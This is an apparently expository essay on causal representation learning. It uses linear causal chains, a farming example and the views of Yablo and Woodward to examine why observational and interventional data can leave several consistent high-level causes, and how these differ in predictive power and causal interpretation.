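Georges Darmois and V. P. Skitovich independently proved in the early 1950s that if two weighted sums of the same independent random variables are independent of each other, then every variable with a non-zero weight in both sums must be normal. *DirectLiNGAM* (Shimizu, Inazumi and colleagues, 2011) uses this theorem to work out a causal order from purely observational data. The method regresses the other variables on a given variable. If that variable has no causes within the system, the residuals are independent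 of it, but if it does have causes, non-normal noise makes at least one residual depend on it.

Here the two sums are Z, where Uj has weight zj, and the residual, where it has weight yj − zj. If Uj isn't normal, one of these weights must be zero, so Uj goes entirely into the cause or entirely into the residual. If the noises at X3 and X4 are coin flips, only the four corners of the circle remain as solutions. The same is true if only one of the two noises is non-normal. If that noise is U3, its term in the condition is zero, which leaves z4(1 − z4) = 0, so U4 must also go entirely into one or the other. A continuum of solutions requires at least two unintervened variables with normal noise.

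Non-normality never reduces the number of explanations to one, though. X2, X3 and X4 all survive, and so does X2 + X4 − X3. (The theorem applies to high-level models in which Z and the residual may have any distribution. If both had to be normal, coin flips might leave no exact explanation at all.)

In practice even this reduction may not happen, because the linear TCR algorithm doesn't compare whole distributions. Kekić and colleagues (2025) write the full divergence as a sum of two parts. The first measures how far the simulated distribution is from the normal distribution with the same means and covariances, and the second measures how far that normal distribution is from the high-level model. The linear algorithm minimises only the second part. Every point on the circle has the right means and covariances, so the algorithm would give them all a perfect score, whether the noise is normal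 or comes from coin flips.

The nonlinear version adds a penalty that grows as the distribution of Z departs from a normal one. In the example with coin flips at X3 and X4, the penalty would favour X2, which contains only the normal noises U1 and U2. If the coin flips were at X1 and X2 instead, it would favour X4, which contains the most normal noise to smooth out the coin flips. The penalty can break the tie, but the choice then depends on where the non-normal noise enters, which has little to do with what causes Y.

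### Mediators with little or no noise

The uniqueness theorem assumes that every variable has some private noise, which a simulation without random terms lacks. If U3 is always zero, z3 can take any value, but as in the shorter chain, this doesn't change the value of Z. (The Darmois–Skitovich theorem allows such mixtures because, as Forré notes, a constant counts as a normal variable with variance zero.) In the chain with two mediators, the remaining condition is z4(1 − z4) = 0, which leaves two distinct explanations, X2 (or equivalently X3) and X4. If U4 is also always zero, X2, X3 and X4 all coincide, so there is only one explanation.

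One might expect a very small noise to behave almost like no noise, but the set of solutions changes abruptly. If U3 has variance 0.01, the circle becomes a long ellipse through the same four corners, and z3 ranges from about −4.5 to 5.5. At the far end of the ellipse the explanation is

Z ≈ −4.52X2 + 5.02X3 + 0.5X4.

X2 and X3 are nearly equal in every run, so the two large weights mostly cancel, and the remainder magnifies U3 enough to offset the covariance from U4. The smaller the noise, the larger the weights can become. Large weights of opposite sign on neighbouring time steps may therefore result from this ambiguity, and don't necessarily mean that the difference between the two steps matters for Y. A penalty on large weights would remove these extreme solutions, but it wouldn't determine which corner to choose.

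### Direct edges that bypass the mediators

So far every shift has reached Y through X3 and X4. Now let X2 also affect Y directly, so that Y = X2 + X4 + U5. The circle stays exactly where it was, because it depends only on how the unintervened noises affect Y, and a direct edge from X2 doesn't change that. What changes is the meaning of its points. Shifting X1 or X2 by one unit now raises Y by two, and the explanations become

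Z = (2 − z3)X2 + (z3 − z4)X3 + z4X4.

The corners are 2X2, X2 + X3, X2 + X4 and 2X2 − X3 + X4. The first is X2 in different units, and no other point on the circle is a rescaled single variable.

With α = 2, X4 perfectly predicts the average effect of shifting X2, because the shift raises Y by two units for each unit it raises X4. The loss is still positive because 2X4 counts the mediators' noise twice, so Y − 2X4 equals U5 − U3 − U4, which is negatively correlated with X4.

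If the direct edge is weak, the correlation is also weak, and an experiment of ordinary size may not detect it. A direct edge that is strong enough to detect leaves only one explanation if the explanation must be a single variable, but it does not reduce the number of explanations if weighted sums are allowed.

### Noises that are not independent

The derivation assumes independent noises. Suppose instead that a hidden factor influences both X2 and X3 in the chain with one mediator, so that U2 and U3 have correlation ρ. The covariance between Z and the residual is then (1 − z3)(z3 + ρ). There are still two solutions, but the second is now z3 = −ρ instead of z3 = 0. The first solution, z3 = 1, still gives X3 as the explanation, and the second gives (1 + ρ)X2 − ρX3.

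X2 alone no longer works as an explanation, because its residual contains U3, which is correlated with the U2 in X2. When ρ = 0.5, Y rises by 1.25 units per unit of X2 in undisturbed runs but by only 1 unit when an intervention shifts X2. Hidden common causes can therefore replace the most readable explanation on the intervened side with a less readable one.

### Unintervened variables in other positions

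Kekić and colleagues' proposition covers unintervened variables that lie between the interventions and the target. The general condition depends only on whether a variable's noise reaches Y, not on the variable's position, so an unintervened variable elsewhere in the chain also leaves a second explanation.

If experimenters shift X2 and X3 but not X1 in the chain with three variables before Y, then z2 and z3 must both be 1, but z1 can be 0 or 1. If z1 = 1, the explanation is X3. If z1 = 0, it is X3 − X1, which contains U2, U3 and the two shifts, and X1 becomes part of the residual. When the variables are the states of a system over time, the first explanation attributes Y to the latest state and the second to the change since the start.

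If experimenters shift X1 and X3 but not X2, the two solutions are X3 and X3 − X2 + X1. The second adds what enters at X1 to what enters at X3 and leaves out the noise that enters at X2.

In both cases the second explanation is a contrast of several variables, and X3 is the only single variable that works. In any chain, a single variable is consistent only if no intervention comes after it, because it would miss the effect of a later shift. The number of single-variable explanations is therefore one plus the number of unintervened variables after the last intervention. Unintervened variables earlier in the chain add contrasts. These are easy to overlook when checking only individual variables, but a method that learns weights for all variables at once can return them.

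### Nonlinear summaries

If Z may be any function of the low-level variables, there could be many exact explanations even when experimenters shift every candidate cause. Kekić and colleagues (2025) conjecture that there are infinitely many, as measured by the linear algorithm's loss, whenever the experiments leave out shifts from some region of possible values. They reason that the average of Z has to respond correctly only to the shifts used in the experiments, so one can look for a function that averages to zero under all of those shifts and add it to Z.

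For normal noise, this construction doesn't work if the shifts fill some region, however small, because the average is then an analytic function of the shift, and an analytic function that is zero throughout a region is zero everywhere. But a real experiment uses only finitely many shifts, which can't fill a region, so the averages alone can't rule out such additions.

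## Which explanation predicts the outcome better?

X2 and X3 predict the average effect of a tested shift equally well, but X3 predicts Y better in a single run. Only X3 remains a consistent cause once experimenters shift X3 itself. The figures below come from the chain in which experimenters have so far shifted X1 and X2, and every private noise has variance 1 unless stated otherwise.

### The average effect of a tested shift

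Both models correctly predict that shifting X1 by i1 and X2 by i2 will raise Y by i1 + i2 on average. They also give Y the same, correct distribution, so any prediction about Y made before the run starts is the same under both.

The two models also agree about stronger shifts of the same variables. If the experiments used only shifts between −1 and 1, both models would predict that shifting X1 by 10 raises Y by 10. This prediction is right, but only because the chain is linear. *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation* (2023) considers actions that affect an outcome through an unknown function of an intermediate variable. In that setting, the average outcomes of all the tested actions don't alone determine the effect of an action outside the tested range.

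Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, write that exact consistency entails "no loss in predictive accuracy" for the interventions and noise distributions considered. This holds for distributions but not for individual cases. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, describe two laboratories that decide which patients need further examination, one using a detailed model of lung cancer and the other a simple one. If the models are consistent, both laboratories refer the same proportion of patients, but not necessarily the same patients.

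### The outcome of a single run

Suppose someone has to guess Y from Z after the run. With α = 1 and β = 0, the guess with the smallest average squared error is Z itself, and the error is the residual. The residual is U4, with variance 1, when Z = X3, and U3 + U4, with variance 2, when Z = X2. Y has variance 4 in undisturbed runs, so X3 explains 3/4 of the variance and X2 explains 1/2.

For example, if i1 = 1, i2 = 2 and the four noises are 0.5, −1, 1.5 and 0.2, then X2 = 2.5, X3 = 4 and Y = 4.2. The prediction for Y is 3 from the shifts alone, 2.5 from X2 and 4 from X3. The prediction from X3 is closer than the one from X2 in about 65 percent of runs. X2 is sometimes closer because U3 and U4 can partly cancel.

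If i1 and i2 are independent normal draws with variance 1, the variance of Y rises to 6. Knowing the shifts but not Z explains 1/3 of that variance under either explanation. Seeing X2 explains 2/3 and seeing X3 explains 5/6, with residual variances still 2 and 1, respectively. Stronger shifts bring these shares closer together. If each shift has variance 100, X2 explains 99.0 percent and X3 explains 99.5 percent, although the residual variances do not change. Residual variance is therefore a better basis for comparing the two explanations than the share of variance explained.

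Kekić and colleagues make the same point without numbers when they introduce the example. Because X3 is the direct cause of Y, they call it "a better statistical predictor of the value of Y", but they prefer X2 for causal interpretation. In general, they don't intend their method to find the best predictor. In one of their simulations, a ball rolls between two wells separated by a hump and ends up in one. Its position just before the end would best predict the final well, but the learned cause emphasises the earlier period when the ball either crosses the hump or fails to.

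The advantage of X3 also has a practical limit. If X2 and X3 are successive states of a simulation, a forecast based on X3 can only be made one step later than one based on X2.

### Why a perfect score allows a worse prediction

With Z = X2, the high-level model describes Y as normal with mean X2 and variance 2, which is exactly right. The residual variance is a free parameter, so the consistency loss doesn't penalise a large residual as long as the model describes it correctly. Similarly, a weather forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance of rain every day is well calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of days, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which day to take an umbrella.

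One can make this precise by scoring each prediction with −ln Q(Y | Z), which is small when the model gave a high probability density to the value of Y that occurred. The average score is the sum of two parts:

average of −ln Q(Y | Z) = uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing Z + divergence between the true and the modelled distribution.

Scores are in nats, the unit of information when logarithms are natural (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For a correct normal model with residual variance s², the average score is ½ ln(2πs²) + ½, which is 1.42 nats for X3 and 1.77 nats for X2. The divergence is zero for both, so the entire 0.35-nat difference comes from the remaining uncertainty, which the consistency loss leaves out. An algorithm that minimised the full score would choose X3.

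Zennaro and colleagues give a more extreme example. They reduce a model of smoking and lung cancer to a single variable. The consistency error is then zero by definition, because the reduced model contains no causal relations, but the model also carries no information about the effect of smoking. They therefore propose measuring information loss separately from consistency. But this measure still compares distributions under interventions, so it doesn't evaluate predictions for individual cases either.

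X3 predicts Y better than X2 does, by an amount that depends on U3, the private noise of X3. If U3 has variance v, the residual variance of Y is 1 + v when predicted from X2 and 1 when predicted from X3. In undisturbed runs Y has variance 3 + v, so the share of variance explained is higher for X3 by v/(3 + v).

| Variance of U3 | Residual variance with X2 | Residual variance with X3 | Share explained by X2 | Share explained by X3 |
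|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 | 62% | 69% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 29% | 86% |

The consistency loss is zero for both explanations in every row. In the top row, X2 and X3 are equal in every run, so they predict the outcome equally well.

With two unintervened mediators, the exact solutions form a circle and differ in how well they predict Y. Consistency makes the unintervened noise in Z uncorrelated with the unintervened noise in the residual, so the two variances add up to the same total for every solution, here 2. The more of this variance is in Z, the smaller the prediction error. X4 leaves a residual variance of 1 and explains 80 percent of the variance of Y in undisturbed runs, while X3 explains 60 percent and X2 explains 40 percent. The combination −0.2X2 + 0.6X3 + 0.6X4 explains 76 percent, more than X3, although few people would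 accept it as a cause.

### The effect of shifting X3

Suppose experimenters now raise X3 by 1 without intervening on X1 or X2. On average, Y rises by 1 and X2 doesn't change.

With Z = X2, the model predicts that Y has mean z and variance 2 when X2 = z. Under the new shift, the mean is z + 1 and the variance is still 2, so the mechanism part of the loss is 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 nats. Each run under this shift therefore adds 0.25 on average to the log-likelihood ratio in favour of the true distribution. After 12 runs, the log-likelihood ratio averages 3, which corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1 against the model.

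Changing the intervention map doesn't help. If ω gives the shift of X3 weight w, the model predicts that X2 will rise by w. X2 doesn't rise, so the cause part of the loss becomes w²/4 and the total becomes (1 + w²)/4. The best choice is w = 0, which leaves the loss at 0.25.

With w = 1, the model predicts the distribution of Y perfectly, with mean 1 and variance 4, but for the wrong reason, because it also predicts a rise in X2. The loss is 0.5, twice as large as with w = 0. An experimenter who recorded only Y would see no error. Shifting X3 separates the two explanations only if someone also checks what happens to Z.

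Re-estimating the mechanism reduces the average loss but doesn't eliminate it. If half of the runs include the new shift, the best model with Z = X2 has β = 0.5 and a residual variance of 2.25. It overestimates Y by 0.5 in one half of the runs and underestimates it by 0.5 in the other, and its average loss is about 0.059 nats.

With Z = X3, the old model also fails at first, because by convention ω gives an unintervened variable zero weight. The model predicts that X3 has mean 0, but the mean is 1, which produces a loss of 1/6, or about 0.17 nats, all in the cause part. Setting the weight to 1 makes the loss exactly zero without changing α, β or the residual variance. Experimenters can estimate the weight from the new runs, or calculate it in advance if they know the low-level equations.

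The mechanism from X3 to Y still holds because X3 is the only direct cause of Y. *Causal Structure Learning* explains that the distribution of a variable given its direct causes stays the same under arbitrary interventions on the other variables. This is also true for hard interventions, so if someone fixes X3 at 5, Y has mean 5 and variance 1, as the mechanism predicts.

X3 isn't the better predictor for every new intervention, though. If someone fixes X2 at 5 instead of shifting it, Y has mean 5 and variance 2. If the high-level model allows hard interventions, fixing Z = X2 at 5 reproduces this distribution exactly. With Z = X3, no single high-level intervention of either kind does, because shifting Z until its mean is 5 gives Y a variance of 4, and fixing Z at 5 gives Y a variance of 1. X3 still predicts Y correctly once it is observed, but the model can't predict the variance of Y from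 the intervention alone. TCR as published uses only shifts, so it doesn't cover this case.

A change in U3, the private noise of X3, can also separate the explanations without a deliberate intervention. Raising the mean of U3 by 1 has the same effect as shifting X3 by 1. If the variance of U3 rises from 1 to 4, the residual variance of Y given X2 rises from 2 to 5, so the mechanism from X2 to Y is now wrong. The mechanism from X3 to Y is still right, but the model needs a new distribution for X3, whose variance rises from 3 to 6. Felekis and colleagues specify both the interventions and the noise distributions under which an abstraction must hold, and they train abstractions to limit the worst error over a range of those distributions.

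### How many runs would show the difference?

The most useful quantity to record is Y − X2. If X2 is the cause, the mean of Y − X2 should be the same with and without the shift of X3, whatever weight ω gives that shift. In fact, the mean rises by the size of the shift. Y − X2 has variance 2, so with a shift of 1, a comparison of 32 shifted and 32 undisturbed runs has about an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5 percent significance level. Y alone varies more, so using it would require 63 runs in each condition, and it would leave open the possibility that ω only needs to give the shift a weight of 1.

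The same runs also test X3. The mean of Y − X3 shouldn't change between conditions, and with 32 runs in each, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.25.

The required number of runs grows with the inverse square of the shift. A shift of 0.1 would need about 3,140 runs in each condition. That may be too many for a laboratory, but a simulation can often produce them easily. Kekić and colleagues generated 10,000 simulated runs for their linear experiments. That many runs, split equally between two conditions, would be enough to detect a shift of about 0.08.

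A simulation can also be run twice with the same random numbers, once with the shift of X3 and once without it, so that all the noise cancels. Y then differs by exactly the size of the shift and X2 doesn't differ at all, so a single pair of runs is enough. Kekić and colleagues (2025) instead hold each intervention fixed and draw new noise for every episode. This is the right way to estimate the distributions in the consistency loss, but it takes more runs to detect a small change in the mean.

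The average loss also depends on how often the new shift occurs. If only 1 percent of runs include a shift of X3 by 1, the best model with Z = X2 has an average loss of about 0.0025 nats, which may have little effect on an algorithm that minimises the average. The mismatch in the shifted runs is still close to 0.25 nats, so those runs are better examined separately.

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, found a similar dependence on rare cases in a much larger test. They compiled a sorting program into a neural network and paired it with an explanation that was wrong only when the first item was the smallest. The number of interventions needed to detect the error grew in proportion to the length of the list, and so to the rarity of the triggering case. Apart from this effect, the size of the network made little difference.

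The wider benchmark by Méloux and colleagues covers ten simulated systems and more than thirty ways of scoring an explanation. Scores based on ordinary prediction, including the share of variance explained, didn't reliably separate valid explanations from deliberately broken ones. The only scores that passed all six controlled tests also involved disturbing variables that the explanation had left out. In the chain, this would mean disturbing X3 while holding X2 fixed, which changes Y, but disturbing X1 and X2 while holding X3 fixed does not. For most of the systems, about 30 sampled interventions were enough to tell a broken explanation from a valid one, but that number can't be carried over to the chain, where how many are needed depends on the size of the shift and on the noise.

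## Which explanation is the better causal account?

In the chain, X2 and X3 are both causes of Y. We have to choose between them only because the summary can name just one cause. X3 predicts Y better, but that doesn't settle which one to name, since the best predictor of an outcome isn't always the most useful thing to call its cause.

### The case for the variable that experimenters shifted

Kekić and colleagues prefer X2 for causal interpretation because experimenters have shifted it, and because its shift has a non-zero weight in the intervention map of every explanation with zero loss. If Z is interpreted as X2, "raise Z by one unit" means adding one unit to X2, which experimenters have done, whereas they have never added anything to X3.

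The second reason is true, but it applies equally to both explanations, which share the intervention map ω = (1, 1, 0). Under either explanation, an experimenter who wants to raise Z by one unit can shift X1 or X2 by one unit.

That leaves the first reason, which X1 also satisfies because experimenters shifted it too. X1 is ruled out only because it isn't consistent. So the argument is that X2 is the only single variable that is both consistent and manipulated. It is sensible to want both properties in a summary, because someone who learns that X2 is the cause can change X2 with the equipment that produced the evidence, without assuming anything about untried interventions.

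### The case for the direct cause

X3 is the direct cause of Y, and the explanation with X3 is the only exact one once experimenters shift X3 too. New shifts can therefore rule out the explanation with X2, while the explanation with X3 only needs a weight filled in. The preference for X2 depends on the list of experiments, which can grow without any change in the system.

The dependence is also abrupt, because even tiny random shifts of X3 would make it a manipulated variable and the only exact explanation. Kekić and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in an earlier version of their paper. A variable can count as intervened on in the strict sense and still carry most of the weight in τ, even when those interventions have almost no effect on Y.

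The argument from directness has its own weakness, because "direct" is relative to a list of variables. In a simulation, X3 stops being the direct cause as soon as a finer time grid puts another state between it and Y. If a modeller leaves X3 off the list, X2 becomes the direct cause. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) discusses a related change in the work of the philosopher James Woodward, who first defined causation relative to a chosen set of variables and later dropped this restriction for the most general notion of a cause. Both X2 and X3 are causes of Y in that general sense, whatever else is on the list. The better argument for X3 is therefore what happens when somebody shifts it. (Even this argument is specific to shifts, since hard interventions on X2 favour the model with Z = X2.)

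### A pump and a moisture probe

Suppose a farmer controls a canal gate and a pump. X1 is the water released through the gate, X2 the water that reaches the field, X3 the moisture around the roots and Y the yield. All four are deviations from normal, in units chosen so that the chain's equations hold. The farmer can open the gate further, which shifts X1, or pump extra water onto the field, which shifts X2. A probe measures the soil moisture, X3, but so far the farmer has changed it only by watering. The private noise U3 is mostly rain.

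If the farmer wants to know what two more units of water will do, it doesn't matter which explanation they use, because both predict two more units of yield.

The explanations differ about last year's bad harvest. Irrigation was normal, so X2 was 0, but rainfall was 2 units short, and X3 and Y were both −2. With Z = X3, the yield was low because Z was low. With Z = X2, Z was normal, so the entire shortfall is residual. The first account clearly better explains why the crop failed, even though the farmer can't control the rain.

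Now a neighbour recommends straw mulch, which slows evaporation and raises soil moisture by one unit without extra water. The model with Z = X2 implies no change in yield, because mulch doesn't change how much water reaches the field. The model with Z = X3 predicts one more unit of yield if we replace the conventional zero weight for shifts of X3 with 1.

This prediction assumes that mulch affects the yield only through moisture. Real mulch also keeps down weeds. If that affects the yield, raising soil moisture by one unit has a different effect when the farmer uses mulch than when they use water. Total cholesterol has the same problem. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* describes a constraint that several philosophers and practitioners have adopted in response, which is that a variable is suitable as a cause only if interventions on it are well defined. Soil moisture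 meets this constraint in the idealised chain, where the equations are known. In a real field, the farmer would have to try the mulch to find out whether it does, whereas they already know that the gate and the pump give the same result per unit of water delivered.

### Preferring maps that resemble each other

Kekić and colleagues also propose a rule that would choose between the two explanations. If τ and ω put their weight on different variables, a reader may form two conflicting ideas of what Z is. The rule therefore prefers explanations with a high cosine similarity between the two lists of weights:

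similarity = (τ · ω) / (‖τ‖ ‖ω‖).

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching weights, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. For Z = X3, τ = (0, 0, 1) and ω = (1, 1, 0) have no non-zero weights in the same position, so the similarity is 0. For Z = X2, it is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

The published paper discusses this preference in its appendix, but the stated training objective doesn't include it. With a single cause, that objective doesn't favour X2 over X3. The earlier version's objective included the preference by subtracting the similarity, weighted by an adjustable η, from the consistency loss. On simulated chains with η = 1, the two maps became more alike, but Kekić and colleagues warned that the similarity term can reduce consistency.

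How well the rule works depends heavily on whether it only breaks ties or is traded off against the loss. If it only breaks ties among explanations with zero loss, it works well in the chains where experimenters shift X1 and X2. With two unintervened mediators, the exact explanations form a circle, and X2 has a higher similarity than any other point on it.

When the same preference is a term in the objective, it can select an explanation that the experiments rule out. In the chain where experimenters shift X1, X2 and X3 by independent amounts with variance 1, X3 is the only exact explanation, and its similarity is 1/√3, or about 0.58. For Z = X1, both lists are (1, 0, 0), so the similarity is 1, but the smallest loss is ½ ln(5/3), or about 0.26. With η = 1, X1 scores 0.26 − 1 = −0.74 and X3 scores 0 − 0.58 = −0.58. Lower is better, so X1 ranks above the correct answer, as it does for any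 η above about 0.6. The first variable in a chain always has this advantage in similarity, because nothing upstream of it can add weight to ω.

Even when used only to break ties, the rule doesn't always pick the explanation that people would find easier to read. The table gives the similarity of the exact explanations for three sets of experiments on the chain.

| Variables shifted | Exact explanation | τ | ω | Similarity |
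|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2 | X2 | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 0.71 |
| X1, X2 | X3 | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| X1, X3 | X3 | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | 0.71 |
| X1, X3 | X1 − X2 + X3 | (1, −1, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | 0.82 |
| X1, X2, X3 | X3 | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 0.58 |

If experimenters shift X1 and X3 but not X2, the rule ranks X1 − X2 + X3 above X3 alone, even though X3 is the direct cause, is manipulated, and is the only single variable that works as an explanation.

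A high similarity would be odd evidence that an explanation is correct, because similarity depends on the units of the low-level variables. If X1 is measured in units 100 times larger, the weight of its shift in ω becomes 100, and the similarity for Z = X2 falls from 0.71 to 0.01, even though the system and the experiments are the same.

The zero for X3 also comes from a choice, namely to give untested shifts no weight in ω. If someone did shift X3, the correct weight would be 1, which gives a similarity of 0.58. A weight of 2 gives 0.82, which is higher than for X2, and no experiment so far contradicts that weight. So the rule is a convention, and a reasonable one for someone who wants an explanation in terms of variables they can intervene on. But a high score shouldn't make anyone more confident that Y would stay the same if X3 shifted.

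### Yablo on causes that are too specific

Philosophers have a similar problem when several true causal claims compete to explain one event. In the best-known example, from Stephen Yablo, a pigeon called Sophie is trained to peck at red targets and nothing else, and she pecks at a scarlet one. "The target's being red caused the peck" seems better than "the target's being scarlet caused the peck", because Sophie would have pecked at any other shade of red too. Yablo calls this advantage proportionality, meaning that the cause contains enough to produce the effect and not much more.

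Yablo (2001), in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, states the idea as a rule: something is a cause only if none of its parts screens it off and it screens off everything it is part of. One candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have occurred with the first and without the second. "Part" is used in the sense that being red is part of being scarlet, because anything scarlet is also red.

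The rule doesn't rank X2 and X3, because neither variable's value implies a particular value of the other. It does rule out citing both together. If X3 had been 4 and X2 had been something other than 2.5, Y would have been the same, so "X2 was 2.5 and X3 was 4" is too specific in the way that "scarlet" is.

One could extend the rule to require that a cause screen off every other candidate, whether or not one is part of the other. X3 would then be a better candidate than X2, because once X3 has its value, the value of X2 makes no difference to Y. Yablo calls this stronger requirement superproportionality and rejects it, using an argument he finds in Bertrand Russell. Any cause of a later event works through an intermediate event, which screens off the cause. Repeating this step rules out every earlier event, leaving only causes simultaneous with their effects. Russell used the argument against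 the notion of cause itself, but Yablo thinks it shows that the requirement is absurd.

Preferring X3 merely because it makes X2 redundant faces a serious objection, since on a finer time grid the next state would make X3 redundant in turn. Yablo's view still allows X2 to be a cause, but it gives no reason to prefer X2 to X3.

The claim that X3 screens off X2 is also about what would happen if someone held X3 fixed and changed X2, which no experiment has tested. Undisturbed runs can be used instead here because U4 is independent of the other noises. Among runs with the same X3, the average of Y doesn't vary with X2. If X2 and Y had a hidden common cause, this comparison could mislead, and only an intervention or the low-level equations would settle the matter.

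### Woodward on what a true causal claim leaves out

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, starts from the minimal condition that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The condition doesn't require anyone to have carried out that intervention. X1, X2 and X3 all qualify as causes, and whether experimenters have intervened on a variable affects only how we know that it is a cause. Woodward then argues that true causal claims can still differ in how good they are as explanations. In *The Problem of Variable Choice* (2015), he had already defended the related view that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis.

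Proportionality is one of these further virtues, but Woodward treats it as a matter of degree. His *Proportionality* (The Brains Blog, 2021) describes two ways a causal claim can go wrong. It can assert a dependence that doesn't exist, as in "Sophie pecks at targets of any colour", which makes the claim false. It can also omit a dependence that exists and should be represented, as the "scarlet" claim does, which only makes it less good. Woodward agrees with Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober's objection that proportionality can't be a requirement for truth. If a function gives Y = 6 for both X = 3 and X = 22, "X = 3 caused Y = 6" can be true even though X = 22 would also have given Y = 6.

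By this standard X3 is better. A model with Z = X3 can represent the effects of shifting any of the three variables, whereas one with Z = X2 omits the effect of shifting X3. But people can disagree about which effects "should be represented". A farmer who will only ever use the gate and the pump doesn't need the effect of shifting X3. And calling its absence an omission requires knowing that shifting X3 changes Y. Learning this again requires either performing the untried intervention or knowing the equations.

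Choosing X3 also has a drawback. Woodward insists that an explanation must display the dependence it claims in a form from which people can read off answers, even if those answers already follow in principle from some theory. His example is Richard Feynman, who helped create the fundamental theory of how electrons behave but still said in the 1950s that he didn't understand superconductivity. With the conventional zero in ω, the model with Z = X3 doesn't display the effect of shifting X3 either. It can represent that effect correctly, but only once someone replaces the zero with the right value.

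*Autonomy generalised* builds on Woodward's idea of conditional irrelevance and describes low-level details that matter on their own but stop mattering once the higher-level facts are given. Given X2, changes in X1 no longer matter to Y, but changes in X3 do. Given X3, neither changes in X1 nor changes in X2 matter, so X3 makes more of the system irrelevant. The shifts performed so far don't distinguish X2 from X3 in this respect, because the distribution of Y given X2 is the same in all of those experiments, and so is its distribution given X3. Distinguishing them requires changing X3 while holding X2 fixed.

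Stability, another of Woodward's virtues, is the extent to which a relationship continues to hold when background conditions change. Suppose the farmer moves to sandy soil, where only half the water stays near the roots, so that X3 = 0.5X2 + U3. The effect of X3 on Y is still 1, while the effect of X2 on Y drops to 0.5, which seems to favor X3 again. But the intervention map for X3 also has to change, because a unit of water now raises X3 by only half a unit. The X2 model therefore needs a new mechanism, and the X3 model needs a new intervention map. A farmer who uses either uncorrected model to decide how much to pump will get the wrong answer. The stability of X3 is most useful to someone who measures soil moisture and wants to predict yield.

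### Which actions count as interventions?

All of these arguments assume we can tell when somebody has shifted X3. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) argue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that this is often not obvious. An intervention is an operation inside a mathematical model, so the model predicts nothing about what people do in the world until someone specifies which action corresponds to which intervention.

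They illustrate the problem with an invented conversation. Sofia believes that A causes B, and predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, the distribution of A will not change. Omar does something after which B is 5 but A is always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and asks him to try again. She accepts his action as the right intervention only when A keeps its old distribution, and then takes the result as confirmation. But she would get the same confirmation if B caused A, because she rejects every action that changes A's distribution.

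Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this circular reading, no interventional experiment can refute a causal model that fits the undisturbed data. They also show that any reading with four seemingly desirable properties is circular, and examine five alternatives that avoid the problem. Their proofs are about causal Bayesian networks, which specify each variable's distribution given its direct causes, but they think the same considerations apply to structural causal models.

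A defender of X2 could easily fall into Sofia's position. Suppose the farmer spreads mulch and the yield rises with no change in the water delivered. The defender can say that mulch acts on the target side, where interventions aren't allowed. This reply has some basis, since moving X3 to the target side is what makes X2 an exact explanation. But if the defender can wait for the result before deciding which side an action belongs to, no result could count against X2.

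The defender of X3 also makes a change after the fact, raising the weight for shifts of X3 from 0 to 1. But this change is riskier, because one weight has to fit two results. Moisture and yield each rose by one unit, and earlier experiments had already fixed the slope between them at 1. If the yield had risen by three units, no weight would have fit both results. No weight for shifts of X2 fits in either case, because X2 didn't move.

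Each explanation becomes testable if its defenders say in advance which actions it covers and what each action counts as. They could claim, for example, that extra water from the gate or the pump raises Z, and leave all other actions outside the model. Experiments could refute that claim, but in the chain it is correct with Z = X2. The claim that the yield changes only if the water delivered changes is much stronger, and the mulch is a counterexample. In a simulation it is usually easy to say what an action counts as, because shifting X3 means editing the line of code that computes X3. The farmer would have to argue that mulch changes soil moisture and nothing else that matters to the crop.

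## Does the ambiguity occur in published applications of the method?

The published applications of TCR include a ball rolling between two wells, masses joined by springs, a pendulum controller and a table-tennis robot, all simulated. In the spring system, the experimenters shifted every variable that the method could use to build the cause. In the other three, the candidate causes include variables that nobody shifted, so the published explanations may not be the only ones that fit. How much this matters depends mainly on where the randomness enters.

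### Two mechanical simulations

In the first simulation, the ball starts on the left and friction slows it, so it either stays in the left well or crosses the hump between the wells once and settles in the right one. Kekić and colleagues computed its position and velocity at 101 time points. The target Y is positive if the ball ends up on the right and negative if on the left. At each step they added a random shift to the velocity, like a small push, and some weaker random noise. They never shifted the position, but they let the method use both positions and velocities.

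The learned cause depends on both the ball's position and its velocity. It is higher when the ball moves faster to the right, and lower when the ball is further to the left just before it would reach the hump. A plot of position against velocity for the first 20 time points shows that the learned cause separates runs where the ball has enough momentum to cross the hump from runs where it doesn't.

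A push changes the velocity, which then changes the position, so the positions are mediators that are never intervened on. But a choice like the one between X2 and X3 hardly arises, because the positions have almost no noise of their own. The starting position varies by at most half a millionth of a unit, and each later position follows exactly from the previous position and velocity. All other randomness enters at the velocities, as do the shifts.

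The experiments do not determine how to write Z in terms of positions and velocities. The time points are 0.1 apart, so each position is roughly the previous position plus 0.1 times the previous velocity. After ten steps, the position is roughly the starting position plus 0.1 times the sum of the ten preceding velocities. Replacing a weight of 1 on that position with a weight of 0.1 on each of those velocities therefore leaves Z nearly unchanged in every run. Kekić and colleagues trained this example on the consistency loss alone, with no extra term that would favour one version.

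This is an inference from the equations of motion, not a result in the paper. It means the weights on positions don't show what would happen if somebody moved the ball without changing its velocity. The plot can't distinguish between the two versions because it tests the value of Z, which is the same in both.

The linear uniqueness theorem also predicts this example poorly. In a linear system with shifts of every variable, all the weight would go to the last state before the target, but the learned cause emphasises the time of the crossing. A likely reason is that the distribution of the ball's late position has two peaks, one in each well. The high-level model requires the distribution of Z to simply shift as the pushes get stronger, and the distribution of the late position doesn't do this.

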